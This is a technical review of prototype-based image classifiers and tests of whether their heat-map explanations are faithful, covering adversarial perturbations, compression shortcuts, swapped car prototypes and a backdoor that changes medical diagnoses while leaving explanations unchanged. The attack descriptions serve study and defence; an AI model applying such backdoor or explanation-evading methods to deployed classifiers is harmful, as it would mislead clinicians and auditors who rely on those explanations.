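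### How large sufficient sets are

For photographs, sufficient sets contain many more prototypes than any display shows. The paper tested one ProtoPNet on each of seven datasets. To guarantee a prediction, the step-by-step method needed an average of 239.3 prototypes on CUB, 24.9 on Stanford Cars and 8.8 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. MNIST was the only dataset where the average was below ten, the number of prototypes per class. The paper concludes that nearly all original ProtoPNet explanations are misleading.

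That claim is convincing for birds but too broad for cars. When the network classified a car correctly, the sufficient set averaged only 12.3 scores, so a display of ten may well have been enough for many of those photographs. The average for wrong predictions was 140.6, probably because the winning class had a smaller lead.

The step-by-step method also allows for combinations of scores that no photograph could produce. In its worst case, the heads of many species could all match one photograph equally well while the correct species' remaining prototypes score zero. The sets it finds guarantee the class, but smaller sets might do so for every real image. A method that uses the distances between prototypes rules out some impossible combinations. For correctly classified birds, it needed 671 pairs of patch and prototype on average. The step-by-step method needed the equivalent of about 10,600,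 because each maximum it lists involves all 49 patches. Even 671 pairs are too many to read as an explanation, and for misclassified birds the distance-based method had to list all 98,000.

Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L2*, extended the calculation to networks that measure similarity differently. They included a version of ProtoPNet whose prototypes are bell-shaped distributions instead of single points. The table gives the average number of scores that the step-by-step method needed on CUB and on two Oxford datasets of flowers and pets. (The TesNet figure for pets is calculated from its reported share, 4.4 per cent of the prototypes.)

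| Network | CUB accuracy | CUB | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 | 199 | 99 |
| ProtoPNet with distributions | 81.4% | 95 | 257 | 63 |
| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 | – | – |
| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 | 295 | about 16 |
| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 | 135 | 131 |

PIP-Net's 18 scores on CUB are few enough for a patient person to check. Soria and colleagues attribute the low number to the network's final layer, which has no negative weights and many weights of zero, so an unlisted prototype can help only a few rival classes. A second method that uses these zeros reduces PIP-Net's average to 103 on flowers and 30 on pets. ProtoPool's 67 is nearly a third of all the prototypes in that network, although the number itself is also small.

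The ranking changes from one dataset to the next, and training also affects how many scores a network needs. ProtoPNet needed 239 scores on CUB in the 2025 experiments and 314 in these, with almost the same accuracy. On CUB, the standard deviations for PIP-Net and TesNet are more than twice their averages, so a few photographs must need far more scores than the rest. Even so, the gap between 18 and 314 is probably too large to be explained by differences in training. The design of the final layer seems to determine whether a short display can ever guarantee a prediction.

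A display can still be useful without a guarantee, because a reader may only want to know which prototypes contributed most.

### Birds with removable parts

Deleting a prototype changes the network, and masking pixels produces images unlike any the network was trained on. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, avoid both problems with computer-generated birds. Each bird has a beak, eyes, wings, feet and a tail attached to a neutral body. Each part comes in several versions, 26 across all parts, which allow 2,592 combinations, and 50 of these serve as the species. The program can redraw a bird without its beak against the same background. Hesse and colleagues also removed random parts from half of the training images, so a bird without a beak resembles images the network was trained on.

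The drop in the class total when a part is removed measures that part's actual importance. To compare this with ProtoPNet's explanation, Hesse and colleagues filled each prototype's box with its points and added up the points that fell on each part. Their single-deletion score compares how the two measures rank the five parts. It is 1 if the rankings agree, 0.5 if they are unrelated, and 0 if one is the reverse of the other. Swapping only the two most important parts would give 0.95.

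ProtoPNet's original score was 0.24, which would mean that its explanations tended to rank the parts backwards. Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, traced this result to an error in the published code, and correcting it raised the score to 0.75. They also argue that boxes represent the explanation poorly, since a single box can cover almost the whole bird. When they replaced the boxes with a weighted sum of the heat maps, the score rose to 0.83.

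Other FunnyBirds tests correspond to necessity and sufficiency. The deletion check removes all the parts the explanation marks as important and counts how often the prediction changes. The preservation check keeps only those parts and counts how often the prediction stays the same. An explanation could pass both by marking everything, so the distractibility test measures how many of the unimportant parts and background objects the explanation leaves unmarked. The last column of the table gives the range of scores on each test for the other explanation methods that Hesse and colleagues evaluated.

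| Test | ProtoPNet, boxes | ProtoPNet, heat maps | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single deletion | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.51–0.79 |
| Deletion check | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.53–0.97 |
| Preservation check | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.59–0.99 |
| Distractibility | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.43–0.97 |
| Target sensitivity | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.48–0.99 |

After the correction, ProtoPNet's heat maps rank the parts by importance better than any of the other methods. This is their most favourable result in any of these tests, but it may hold only for ResNet50, the one backbone with corrected figures. In Opłatek and colleagues' original runs, ResNet50 scored 0.73, while VGG19 and DenseNet169 scored 0.48 and 0.49, no better than chance.

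The high scores on the deletion and preservation checks are less impressive than they look, because the explanations mark too much, which makes both checks easier to pass. A distractibility of about 0.6 means that the explanations also mark about 40 per cent of the things that made no difference to the decision.

Target sensitivity tests whether the explanation changes in the right way with the class. The test picks two wrong species that each share two parts with the bird in the image. An explanation for the first species should favour the two parts it shares with the bird, and an explanation for the second should favour the other two. The score expected by chance is 0.5, and ProtoPNet scores 0.64 at best. Rudin criticised saliency maps for looking the same whichever class they were meant to explain, but several saliency methods score above 0.9 here. This doesn't refute Rudin's point about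 score sheets, because the test measures only where the points fall on the bird. The prototypes of the two species may well have had different scores but heat maps too coarse to show which parts were responsible.

All the FunnyBirds results depend on both the score claim and the location claim, so a failure of either could produce a poor result. Removing one part at a time also misses redundancy. If the tail and the wings are each enough to identify the species, removing just one of them might barely change the total.

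Hesse and colleagues also checked whether ProtoPNet at least compares the same kinds of part. Of 1,000 patches that it matched with prototypes, only 510 touched a part that also appeared in the prototype's own patch. In another count, 18.5 per cent of the patches contained four or five different parts, and 26.3 per cent touched none. Yet removing background objects hardly ever affected this network's class totals, so many of the boxes that touched no part were probably misplaced, unless they lay on the bird's body, which doesn't count as a part. If a box with a wing in it is matched with a prototype of a beak, the network may really treat the two as similar, or one of the boxes may just be in the wrong place.

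## Does a high score mean a resemblance a person can see?

When two matched patches look different to a person, the box may be in the wrong place, or the network may really be matching parts that look different. Experimenters can tell which by choosing where the match will appear and changing the pixels there. Hoffmann and colleagues did this in the first of their two experiments on whether patches the network treats as similar also look similar to people.

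### Moving a match from the head to the stomach

They started with a CUB photograph that the network classified correctly, and a prototype that it matched to a sensible place, such as a head prototype matched to the bird's head. Then they computed an adversarial perturbation to move the match somewhere absurd, such as the stomach. The perturbation maximised this difference:

(average similarity at the new cells) − (average similarity at the original cells),

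where both similarities are to the same prototype. The program took 40 small steps and never moved a pixel value more than 8/255, or about 3 per cent of the full range, from the original. It changed only the patches involved in the match and left the rest of the photograph alone.

People can't see the difference between the two photographs, but the heat map now peaks on the stomach. In one example, the stomach's similarity score was higher than the head's had been. The network still classified the altered photographs correctly, which is unsurprising because a match adds the same points to the species' score wherever it occurs.

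Hoffmann and colleagues measured how often the attack works by taking 200 correctly classified test photographs and attacking the five highest-scoring prototypes in each. They counted a photograph as a success if at least one of the five ended up with a higher similarity at the new place than at the old one. They also tested networks that had been adversarially trained, meaning trained on images that already contain perturbations. The table includes each network's accuracy under a standard attack, which tries to change the predicted class.

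| Backbone | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under standard attack | Photographs with a moved match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 75.8% | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 56.3% | 15.8% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34 | Ordinary | 79.6% | 0.0% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-34 | Adversarial | 58.8% | 24.2% | 27.0% |

Adversarial training reduces the success rate by about two thirds, but the network loses about a quarter of its correct answers on ordinary photographs.

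The success rates overstate how easily any particular match can move, because a photograph counts as a success if any one of its five attempts works. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of 41 per cent per prototype would produce ResNet-34's 93.0 per cent. The count also includes moves to any other patch, so some of the new matches may have been more plausible than a head matched to a stomach.

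This experiment is better evidence about resemblance than about location. The noise was where the match appeared, so a heat map that peaks there is arguably correct. But the stomach still looks like a stomach, so a high score can occur without any resemblance that a person can see.

Natural photographs don't contain noise computed for a particular prototype, so it doesn't follow that ordinary matches between two heads depend on invisible patterns. Ordinary classifiers are also vulnerable to adversarial noise. In *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026) attacked eight ballot-reading classifiers, most of them ordinary networks, and found that attacks can succeed even when the attacker doesn't know a network's weights or architecture.

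### Matches that depend on file compression

The second experiment uses JPEG compression instead of a deliberate attack. JPEG compression shrinks image files by discarding fine detail, which leaves faint traces in the picture. Hoffmann and colleagues chose 100 of the 200 CUB species at random, compressed all their training photographs heavily (to a quality of 20 per cent), and trained three ProtoPNets on the resulting mix of compressed and uncompressed photographs. They then tested the networks on photographs compressed in the same way and on the uncompressed originals. The last two columns give the results for networks trained with random compression as a remedy.

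| Backbone | Compressed as in training | Uncompressed | With remedy, compressed | With remedy, uncompressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% | 74.7% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% | 76.6% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% | 74.6% | 76.3% |

The photographs of the other 100 species were the same in both tests, so the whole loss comes from the species with compressed training photographs. Accuracy on those species must have fallen by 63 to 72 percentage points. When the test photographs were compressed as in training, the networks were also 3 to 5 points more accurate than the same backbones trained on ordinary photographs. This is probably because a network that can detect compression can rule out half of the species.

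Hoffmann and colleagues also recorded the best-matching prototype and its similarity score for compressed photographs that the network classified correctly, then gave the network the uncompressed versions. In their examples, the score drops sharply, although the two versions look almost the same. Different prototypes also score highest, so the display would show different reasons for what looks like the same picture.

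They present this as a test of whether patches that look alike to people also get high scores. The result also counts against the converse claim, that a high score means a resemblance people can see. The prototypes of the compressed species come from compressed photographs. When one of them matches the head in a compressed test photograph, the viewer sees two heads and attributes the match to their likeness. The heads do look alike, but much of the score disappears when the compression is removed, so the likeness can't be the whole reason for the match.

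No heat map could have shown this, because a map can only mark a region, and the traces cover the whole photograph, including the head.

The set-up is extreme, since compression separated the two halves of the species perfectly. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that something similar could happen when training photographs come from different sources. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation between an image's class and its compression settings in ImageNet, the collection on which most ProtoPNet backbones are first trained. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association was 0.047 in the standard version and 0.067 in a larger one. Networks trained on the larger version were more sensitive to compression.

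To test whether a correlation between compression settings and class makes networks sensitive to compression, Stojnić and colleagues recompressed ImageNet with correlations of different strengths and trained ordinary ResNet50 classifiers on each version. Stronger correlations made the networks more sensitive to compression and less accurate on the original test photographs, though weak ones caused no noticeable loss of accuracy. The effect is therefore probably much smaller in most datasets than in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment, but it's unlikely to be zero.

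To address this, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed each training image with a probability of 50 per cent, whatever its species. The gap between the two test sets shrank to less than 2 points, and the scores of the top prototypes changed less. This remedy requires knowing which trace to remove. Stojnić and colleagues found a more general remedy. They combined blurring, colour changes and conversion to greyscale during training, which reduced sensitivity to both image processing and camera type. However, this might also remove useful evidence for birds that differ mainly in colour.

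### Changing one visual property at a time

A researcher can look for the reason behind a match by changing one property of the photograph and measuring how the similarity score responds. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, did this for five properties:

- **Hue:** shift the colours, so that a blue bird becomes purple.
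- **Saturation:** blend the photograph with its greyscale version.
- **Contrast:** blend it with a uniform grey of average brightness.
- **Shape:** shift the pixels along a wave in both directions, which bends the outlines.
- **Texture:** apply a noise filter that smooths fine patterns but keeps the overall shape.

The comparison is fair only if the five changes are equally strong, so Nauta and colleagues adjusted them until each moved the backbone's output by the same average distance. If a backbone hardly responded to hue, they would have had to shift the colours further to move its output as far as the other changes did. The results can therefore show that one prototype is unusually sensitive to hue, but not that hue matters more than shape to the network as a whole.

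The importance of a property for one photograph is the similarity before the change minus the similarity after it, measured at the same grid cell. To describe a prototype in general, Nauta and colleagues average this difference over all the training photographs:

importance = Σ g(k) × (g(k) − ĝ(k)) / Σ g(k), summed over all photographs k,

where g(k) is the similarity before the change and ĝ(k) the similarity after it. Weighting by g(k) reduces the influence of photographs that don't contain the part. For example, suppose three photographs have scores of 5, 4 and 0.5, and a hue shift lowers them by 2, 1 and 0. The plain average is 1, but the weighted average is 14/9.5, or about 1.47, because the third photograph hardly matched in the first place.

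They applied the method to a ProtoPNet with a DenseNet-121 backbone and 78.3 per cent accuracy on CUB. Saturation and contrast had only moderate effects. The importance of shape, texture and especially hue varied widely between prototypes, so no single property explains the matches in general.

Many of the results match what a viewer would guess, such as the importance of hue for a yellow patch, but others don't. For a prototype that shows webbed red feet, the scores indicate that hue is important, although a viewer might expect it to respond to the shape of the feet. Its closest matches from other species are red feet without webbing. Another prototype shows a red eye, but hue matters little, and the closest matches have dark and light stripes around the eye. Four prototypes of the white pelican look much the same to a person, but in one test photograph the first responded mostly to shape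 and contrast, two others to hue, and the fourth to texture.

These cases are direct evidence against the resemblance claim as viewers would normally apply it. The pictures in each pair share a visible feature, but a viewer could easily mistake which feature it is. Unlike the head-on-stomach experiment, these cases involve only ordinary photographs and mild changes.

The method alters the whole photograph, so part of a score's change may come from the surroundings of the patch. The properties also overlap, since smoothing the texture can soften an outline. Nauta and colleagues checked whether training and test photographs give the same importance scores, and report no significant difference. But their p-values are far below 0.05, which would normally indicate a significant difference. With 2,000 prototypes, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so the scores may still be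 stable enough to use.

A list of five properties can also leave out the one responsible for the matches. Hoffmann and colleagues' compression test is in effect a sixth alteration, and a researcher who didn't think to try it would have attributed the matches to something else.

### Do prototypes keep to the same body part?

Another test is whether a prototype always matches the same part. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) describe a ProtoPNet prototype that shows a rusty blackbird's neck but has its best matches at the eyes, beak or neck of other photographs. In a second network, which recognised 30 kinds of object with 97.0 per cent accuracy, a prototype of a snowmobile's skis matched wheels, tracks and whole vehicles. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues blame imprecise upsampling, so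 these examples may reflect errors in locating the match as much as a lack of resemblance.

Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, turned this kind of check into two scores. They use the labels in CUB that mark 15 body parts in each photograph. The consistency score takes four steps:

1. Enlarge the prototype's similarity map and centre a box of 72 by 72 pixels on its highest point.
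2. Record which labelled parts lie inside the box.
3. Repeat this for every test photograph of the prototype's species.
4. Call the prototype consistent if some part lies inside the box in at least 80 per cent of them.

The consistency score is the percentage of prototypes that are consistent. The stability score is the average percentage of photographs in which the box contains exactly the same parts after random noise is added. The table gives the range of results across five backbones.

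| Network | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0–21.5% | 19.8–28.9% | 68.7–73.2% |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1–31.6% | 53.8–60.4% | 78.0–80.2% |
| ProtoPool | 32.4–48.5% | 55.3–62.7% | 78.4–82.0% |
| TesNet | 46.8–63.1% | 58.2–67.5% | 81.4–84.8% |
| Huang and colleagues' network | 56.5–72.0% | 63.5–72.1% | 82.5–86.5% |

At least two thirds of ProtoPNet's prototypes fail the consistency test, even though the box covers a tenth of the photograph and has to contain only one recurring part. Huang and colleagues conclude that most of the prototypes are not interpretable. They also find that more accurate networks tend to have higher scores, and they attribute this to the benefit of comparing the same parts.

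However, a heat map can agree with labelled body parts without being faithful to the network's calculation. If a programmer replaced the drawing code with a bird-head detector that put the peak of every map on the head, consistency and stability would be close to 100 per cent, but the maps would have nothing to do with that calculation. A prototype that always matched heads because of compression traces would also score highly on both.

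A prototype can fail the test and still be easy to understand. If it responds to yellow feathers on the wing in one photograph and on the belly in another, it's inconsistent by this measure, but a viewer could easily learn that it detects yellow feathers.

Both scores also take the location from the upsampled map, so a low score can come from either the network or the drawing procedure. ProtoTree has the lowest scores in the table, but its heat maps did hardly better than chance in the deletion test, so its prototypes may be more consistent than they appear from the boxes.

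Researchers still use both scores. *OPAL* (2026), which introduces another prototype network, reports them for only one of its five datasets because the others lack part labels. It also suggests that LucidPPN may have the highest consistency score in its comparison partly because it was trained with outlines of body parts. Such training could raise the score without making the explanation more faithful.

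*Engram Memory Network* (2026) measures resemblance more directly than a count of body parts does, using two automatic metrics that estimate how alike two pictures look to people. On these metrics, its network did 17 per cent better on average than the best earlier one. But two pictures can look alike and still have matched for another reason, as the compressed birds did. *DisParQ* (2026) similarly distinguishes scoring a map against part labels from testing whether the map marks the region that drives the prototype.

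### Classifying birds with prototypes of cars

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, attacked the prototypes. They trained ProtoViT, Ma and colleagues' transformer network, to recognise the bird species in CUB. They then searched the photographs in Stanford Cars for the patches closest to each bird prototype, replaced the prototypes with those patches, and fine-tuned the network. In another version, the new prototypes came from photographs of 13 bird species that are not in CUB. The table gives the accuracy on CUB.

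| Backbone | Original prototypes | Prototypes from other birds | Prototypes from cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

With the best backbone, replacing every bird prototype with part of a car lowers accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. In one example, the main reason for classifying a bird as a least auklet is that its eye matches a car's headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of a possible 4.

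A likely explanation is that the final layer uses the prototypes as reference points, much as a hiker can work out a position from the distances to enough landmarks of any kind. The layer can identify a species from an image's similarities to 2,000 reference vectors, whatever the pictures behind them show. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that the prototypes depict meaningful parts of birds.

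This weakens the argument from projection. Each car prototype is a copy of a patch from a real photograph, and the network does compare the bird with it. The totals on the score sheet would still be correct, but the comparisons would make no sense to an ornithologist.

The attack doesn't show that ordinary bird prototypes are equally meaningless. It requires full access to the network, and anyone who saw a whole car in the display would notice. Baniecki and Biecek warn that small crops would make the substitution harder to spot. Some of the pairs look reasonable, such as a black wing and a black car door, or blue feathers and blue paint. Baniecki and Biecek argue that viewers who expect a likeness tend to find one, including with genuine bird prototypes.

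PIP-Net has no projection step, so this attack doesn't work on it. Baniecki and Biecek instead gave it a backdoor that doesn't show up in the explanation. Their networks classify skin lesions as benign or malignant and bone X-rays as normal or abnormal. They placed one of four small patterns in a random corner of the image, then fine-tuned each network to give the opposite answer when a pattern was present while keeping its internal features close to those for the same image without the pattern. The explanation therefore stays almost the same when the diagnosis changes.

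The pattern changed the prediction in 75 to 91 per cent of images, depending on the dataset and backbone, and accuracy on normal images fell by at most about 5 points. A second version dropped the requirement to keep the features of the marked images unchanged, so the network could display new, convincing evidence for the wrong diagnosis. This version succeeded in 78 to 97 per cent of images. The disguise sometimes failed, and the display then highlighted the pattern in the corner.

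In Gautam and colleagues' experiment with the yellow square, PRP exposed a mark that the heat maps had missed. PRP may also reveal these patterns, but Baniecki and Biecek did not test it. None of the photographs that illustrate the prototypes contains a pattern, so a hospital that buys a prototype network can't rule out a backdoor by looking through its prototypes.

Baniecki and Biecek recommend concept bottleneck models for uses where security matters. These networks learn from labelled examples to predict named features, such as a red bill, and then derive the class from those features. It is harder for an attacker to replace a labelled feature with a headlight than to replace an unnamed vector with one. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that prototypes learned without such labels may capture recurring visual patterns instead of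 concepts people use. But the labels are expensive to produce, and Baniecki and Biecek knew of no research on whether concept bottleneck models resist backdoors better than prototype networks do.

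## Can a network be built whose heat map is accurate?

The networks in the deletion and attack tests mostly had ordinary backbones, which let a latent patch depend on much or all of the photograph. Several designers have since tried to change the network so that a similarity score comes from the pixels in the box. The most thorough approach prevents distant pixels from affecting the latent patch.

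### Cutting off distant pixels

In 2023 Carmichael and colleagues introduced PixPNet, which keeps most of ProtoPNet's design but removes the last layers of the backbone to narrow its receptive field. For example, if VGG13 ends after the fourth of its five blocks of layers, each latent patch depends on a square at most 76 pixels wide, about a third of the photograph's width.

To decide where to cut, they trained many shortened networks on ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet, and looked for those that had both a small receptive field and high accuracy. They call the desired range of field sizes the "Goldilocks" zone, where the field is small enough to show a part of an object but large enough to classify it.

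PixPNet then replaces upsampling with two algorithms. The first, FunctionalRF, works out exactly which pixels can affect each number in the network:

1. Each pixel starts with a receptive field that contains only itself.
2. For every number that a layer computes, the algorithm finds the earlier numbers that go into it and combines their receptive fields.
3. It merges the resulting rectangles where possible, which saves time and memory.

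Suppose the first two layers have windows three positions wide. In the first layer, the number at row 10 and column 10 depends on the pixels in rows and columns 9 to 11. In the second layer, the number at the same position depends on first-layer numbers in rows and columns 9 to 11, which in turn depend on pixels in rows and columns 8 to 12. The algorithm continues this way up to the latent patches. It also handles networks with branches and accounts for the photograph's borders.

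To show where a prototype matched, PixPNet marks the receptive field of the winning cell. The second algorithm draws the heat map:

1. Start with a value of zero at every pixel.
2. For each cell of the similarity map, find the rectangle of pixels in its receptive field.
3. Multiply the cell's similarity by a bell-shaped weight that is highest at the centre of the rectangle.
4. At each pixel in the rectangle, keep whichever is larger, the new value or the one already there.

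A pixel that lies in two receptive fields with weighted similarities of 2 and 5 gets a value of 5. Taking the larger value instead of the average matches the network's max pooling.

Changing pixels outside the box can't lower the similarity score, because no chain of operations connects them to the winning cell. Changing them could raise the score if another cell became a better match, but the box would then move to that cell. If Sacha and colleagues ran their attack outside a box drawn this way, the activation wouldn't change, however strong the attack.

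The colours have no such guarantee. Every cell has some similarity to the prototype, so the heat map usually extends over the whole photograph. Inside the box, the bell-shaped weight ranks the pixels, and its shape doesn't depend on what the photograph shows. Carmichael and colleagues chose it because Luo and colleagues had found that central pixels usually matter most. The weight also falls off slowly, so a corner pixel gets about 78 per cent of the central pixel's weight. If a score came entirely from a bill at the edge of the box, the map would not show this.

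### What a small receptive field costs

The table gives PixPNet's accuracy on uncropped photographs for backbones of different lengths. The second column is the average share of the photograph that a latent patch can depend on.

| Backbone | Receptive field | CUB | Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, four blocks | 8.3% | 72.9% | – |
| VGG13, four blocks | 9.7% | 75.3% | – |
| VGG16, four blocks | 15.7% | 76.4% | 80.1% |
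| VGG19, four blocks | 22.8% | 77.1% | – |
| VGG13, five blocks | 33.5% | 78.1% | 81.7% |
| VGG16, five blocks | 52.5% | 79.8% | 84.9% |
| VGG19, five blocks | 70.4% | 80.1% | 86.4% |
| ResNeXt, three stages | 100% | 81.8% | – |

PixPNet's best result on CUB comes from a network whose latent patches depend on the whole photograph, so its box covers the whole photograph. With a receptive field of 52.5 or 70.4 per cent, the guarantee holds but isn't much use, because the box covers most of the bird and a lot of the background. Only the first few rows have boxes small enough to show a part of a bird. Accuracy falls by 6.5 percentage points from the last row to the VGG13 with four blocks. On cars, reducing the receptive field from 70.4 to about 16 per cent lowers accuracy by 6.4 points.

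The receptive field isn't the only cause of these differences, since the networks with larger fields also tend to have more layers. The type of backbone can matter more. A shortened ResNet18 with a receptive field of 15.4 per cent reached 57.2 per cent on CUB, nearly 20 points below the VGG16 with almost the same field.

Compared with ProtoPNet, though, PixPNet seems to lose little accuracy. The original single ProtoPNet networks reached 72.7 to 75.7 per cent on uncropped photographs, about the same as PixPNet with boxes a tenth the size of the image. The comparison isn't exact, because the two also differ in similarity formula, final layer and training procedure. Carmichael and colleagues found that ProtoPNet's published code uses accuracy on the test photographs to influence training, which may make its reported figures slightly too high. They tuned PixPNet on separate photographs.

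The relevance ordering test was used to compare PixPNet's map with upsampling. In this test, the pixels of a photograph gradually replace those of a random image, in the order of importance given by the map. With the four-block VGG13, the similarity score recovered fully after 13 per cent of the pixels with PixPNet's map, and after 84.1 per cent with upsampling. But the average recovery over the whole test was 97 per cent with PixPNet's map and 88 per cent with upsampling. So in this network upsampling also finds most of the important pixels early, but finds the last few much later. This suggests that a narrow receptive field makes even upsampling reasonably accurate.

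PixPNet's map also beat PRP, the saliency method that did best in most of the deletion tests. With a shortened ResNet50, average recovery was 58 per cent for PixPNet's map, 42 for upsampling and 34 for PRP. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier results, where PRP clearly beat upsampling on ResNet50. One possible reason is that PixPNet's map fills in a compact area from the centre outwards, while PRP's pixels may be scattered. Even if they are the right pixels, the network may recognise little in them when they are surrounded by random noise.

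PixPNet's final layer also makes the score claim easier to check. It adds up each class's own ten similarity scores, with no weights and no contributions from other classes' prototypes. Carmichael and colleagues count ten numbers behind each class total, compared with 4,000 in ProtoPNet (2,000 scores and 2,000 weights). A reader still needs the other classes' totals to see why the predicted class scored highest.

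### Training the score to ignore the surroundings

Sacha and colleagues leave the backbone as it is and train it to depend less on pixels outside the highlighted area. Their method adds these steps for each training image:

1. Run the network on the image and pick a random prototype of the correct class.
2. Enlarge that prototype's similarity map and find the top 10 per cent of the pixels.
3. Black out all the other pixels and run the network again.
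4. Compare the two similarity maps and penalise the difference.

The penalty, called the alignment loss, is

L = ‖s − s′‖,

where s is the similarity map for the original image, s′ is the one for the masked image, and the bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared differences. A weight of up to 10 sets how much this loss counts against the others. The second run through the network lengthens training by about 40 per cent.

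They combine the loss with random masking, which adds almost no time. For half of the training images, the program chooses one to six rectangles in random places and either adds noise to them or fills them with grey or noise. Each side of a rectangle is between a tenth and a half as long as the corresponding side of the image.

The table shows how the best version of the remedy for each network changed the results of the attack, which alters the pixels outside the box. Each cell gives the figure without the remedy, then with it.

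| Network and dataset | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, CUB | 24.0% → 8.5% | 23.7% → 1.7% | 13.5 → 1.6 | 76.4% → 76.5% | 68.2% → 74.0% |
| TesNet, CUB | 16.0% → 9.0% | 3.4% → 0.1% | 2.9 → 0.4 | 81.6% → 82.6% | 75.8% → 81.5% |
| ProtoPool, CUB | 31.8% → 30.0% | 11.2% → 8.4% | 4.5 → 4.1 | 80.8% → 81.2% | 76.0% → 77.4% |
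| ProtoTree, CUB | 27.7% → 20.7% | 6.5% → 1.7% | 12.7 → 6.2 | 82.5% → 82.9% | 70.4% → 78.0% |
| ProtoPNet, Cars | 35.3% → 12.5% | 28.4% → 1.3% | 6.4 → 1.2 | 88.1% → 88.0% | 78.1% → 86.4% |

For ProtoPNet, the attack now lowers the score by less than a tenth as much as before, and the network is just as accurate on ordinary photographs. ProtoPool hardly benefits, and its boxes still move almost as far as before. Sacha and colleagues suggest that ProtoPool has less to gain because its similarity score already favours matches in one small area.

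The effects of the remedy's two parts, random masking and the alignment loss, depend on the dataset. On CUB, masking alone reduced ProtoPNet's activation change from 23.7 to 5.0 per cent, and TesNet's best version doesn't use the alignment loss. On cars, masking alone barely changed ProtoPNet's figure (28.4 to 28.3 per cent), while the loss alone reduced it to 1.7 per cent. But with the loss alone, the attack still lowered the network's accuracy on cars by about 10 points, and adding the masks reduced this drop to 1.4 points.

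Too much weight on the loss can also lower ordinary accuracy. With a weight of 10, ProtoTree's fell to 72.4 per cent, ten points below the original. Replacing the sharp-edged mask with one that fades gradually made ProtoTree's scores more vulnerable to the attack unless random masking was added.

The loss doesn't quite match the location claim, because it compares all 49 similarities and not just the winning one. If the winning cell keeps its value in the masked image but two cells over the blacked-out wing each change by 1, the loss is √2 even though the score hasn't changed. The loss would penalize even a network in which each cell depended only on its own square of pixels, since a black square and a wing generally differ in their similarity to a head prototype. Comparing only the winning cell would train more directly for an accurate box.

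### A stable score isn't always a local one

A score might change little under an attack on the surroundings because it doesn't depend on them, or because the network has become less sensitive to small changes anywhere. Random masking with noise could plausibly have both effects. An attack outside the box can't show which effect is responsible, but an equally strong attack inside it could, because scores that had become local should still fall sharply.

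Schlinge and colleagues encountered the same ambiguity in 2025 when they compared ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net. They gave all three a ResNet50 backbone with a 7 by 7 grid and calculated 22 measures of interpretability. Mild noise outside PRP's boxes changed PIP-Net's scores and matches less than those of the other two networks. Schlinge and colleagues conclude that PRP works best for networks whose prototypes respond to clearly separate features, as PIP-Net's do.

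They also altered whole photographs slightly, using noise, blur, JPEG compression and small changes in brightness, contrast and colour. PIP-Net was again the most stable of the three. Its training easily explains this, because it is trained to assign the same prototype to two altered copies of a patch. The noise outside the box may therefore have had little effect only because noise anywhere in the image has little effect on PIP-Net. PRP's maps may still be better for PIP-Net, but this test can't establish that.

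PIP-Net has advantages that don't depend on the heat map. It was the most accurate of the three on CUB, at 74.0 per cent, compared with 70.2 for ProtoPNet and 67.3 for ProtoPool. On an average bird photograph, only 68 of its prototypes scored more than a tenth as high as the best match, compared with about 1,350 of ProtoPNet's. Showing only a few prototypes therefore leaves out much less of PIP-Net's calculation. But even PIP-Net's prototypes mostly covered several body parts across the test photographs.

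### Training the map to fall on the object

In medical images, an expert can mark the region a classifier should use. *IAIA-BL* (2021), by Barnett, Schwartz, Chen, Rudin and colleagues, describes a prototype network that classifies masses in mammograms. Its training uses regions marked by radiologists and penalizes prototypes that respond outside them. The aim is for the network to judge a mass by its visible features, such as its margin, instead of by the surrounding tissue.

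Lin and Wright (2026), in *Diverse by Design*, use a similar penalty for birds in their network DAPL. It relies on the outline of the bird in each CUB photograph and starts from the share of a prototype's total similarity that falls on the background:

B = (sum of similarities on the background) / (sum of all similarities).

The penalty is the amount by which B exceeds a threshold, or zero if B is below it. If a map's similarities add up to 20, with 9 of that on the background, B is 9/20, or 0.45. With a threshold of 0.3, the penalty is 0.15. The network also takes its prototypes only from training patches that lie mostly on the bird.

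Accuracy on CUB hardly changed, rising from 81.57 to 81.69 per cent, and in Lin and Wright's examples the highlights move from the background onto the bird. Allowing some background seems to help, since accuracy in a separate series of runs was 82.0 per cent with a threshold of 0.25 and 80.8 per cent with a threshold of 0.01.

However, the penalty applies to the similarity map, not to the pixels that produced it. DAPL's backbone is DenseNet161, and each of its latent patches can depend on the whole photograph. The network can therefore satisfy the penalty by ignoring the background, as intended, or by carrying background information into the cells over the bird and matching it there.

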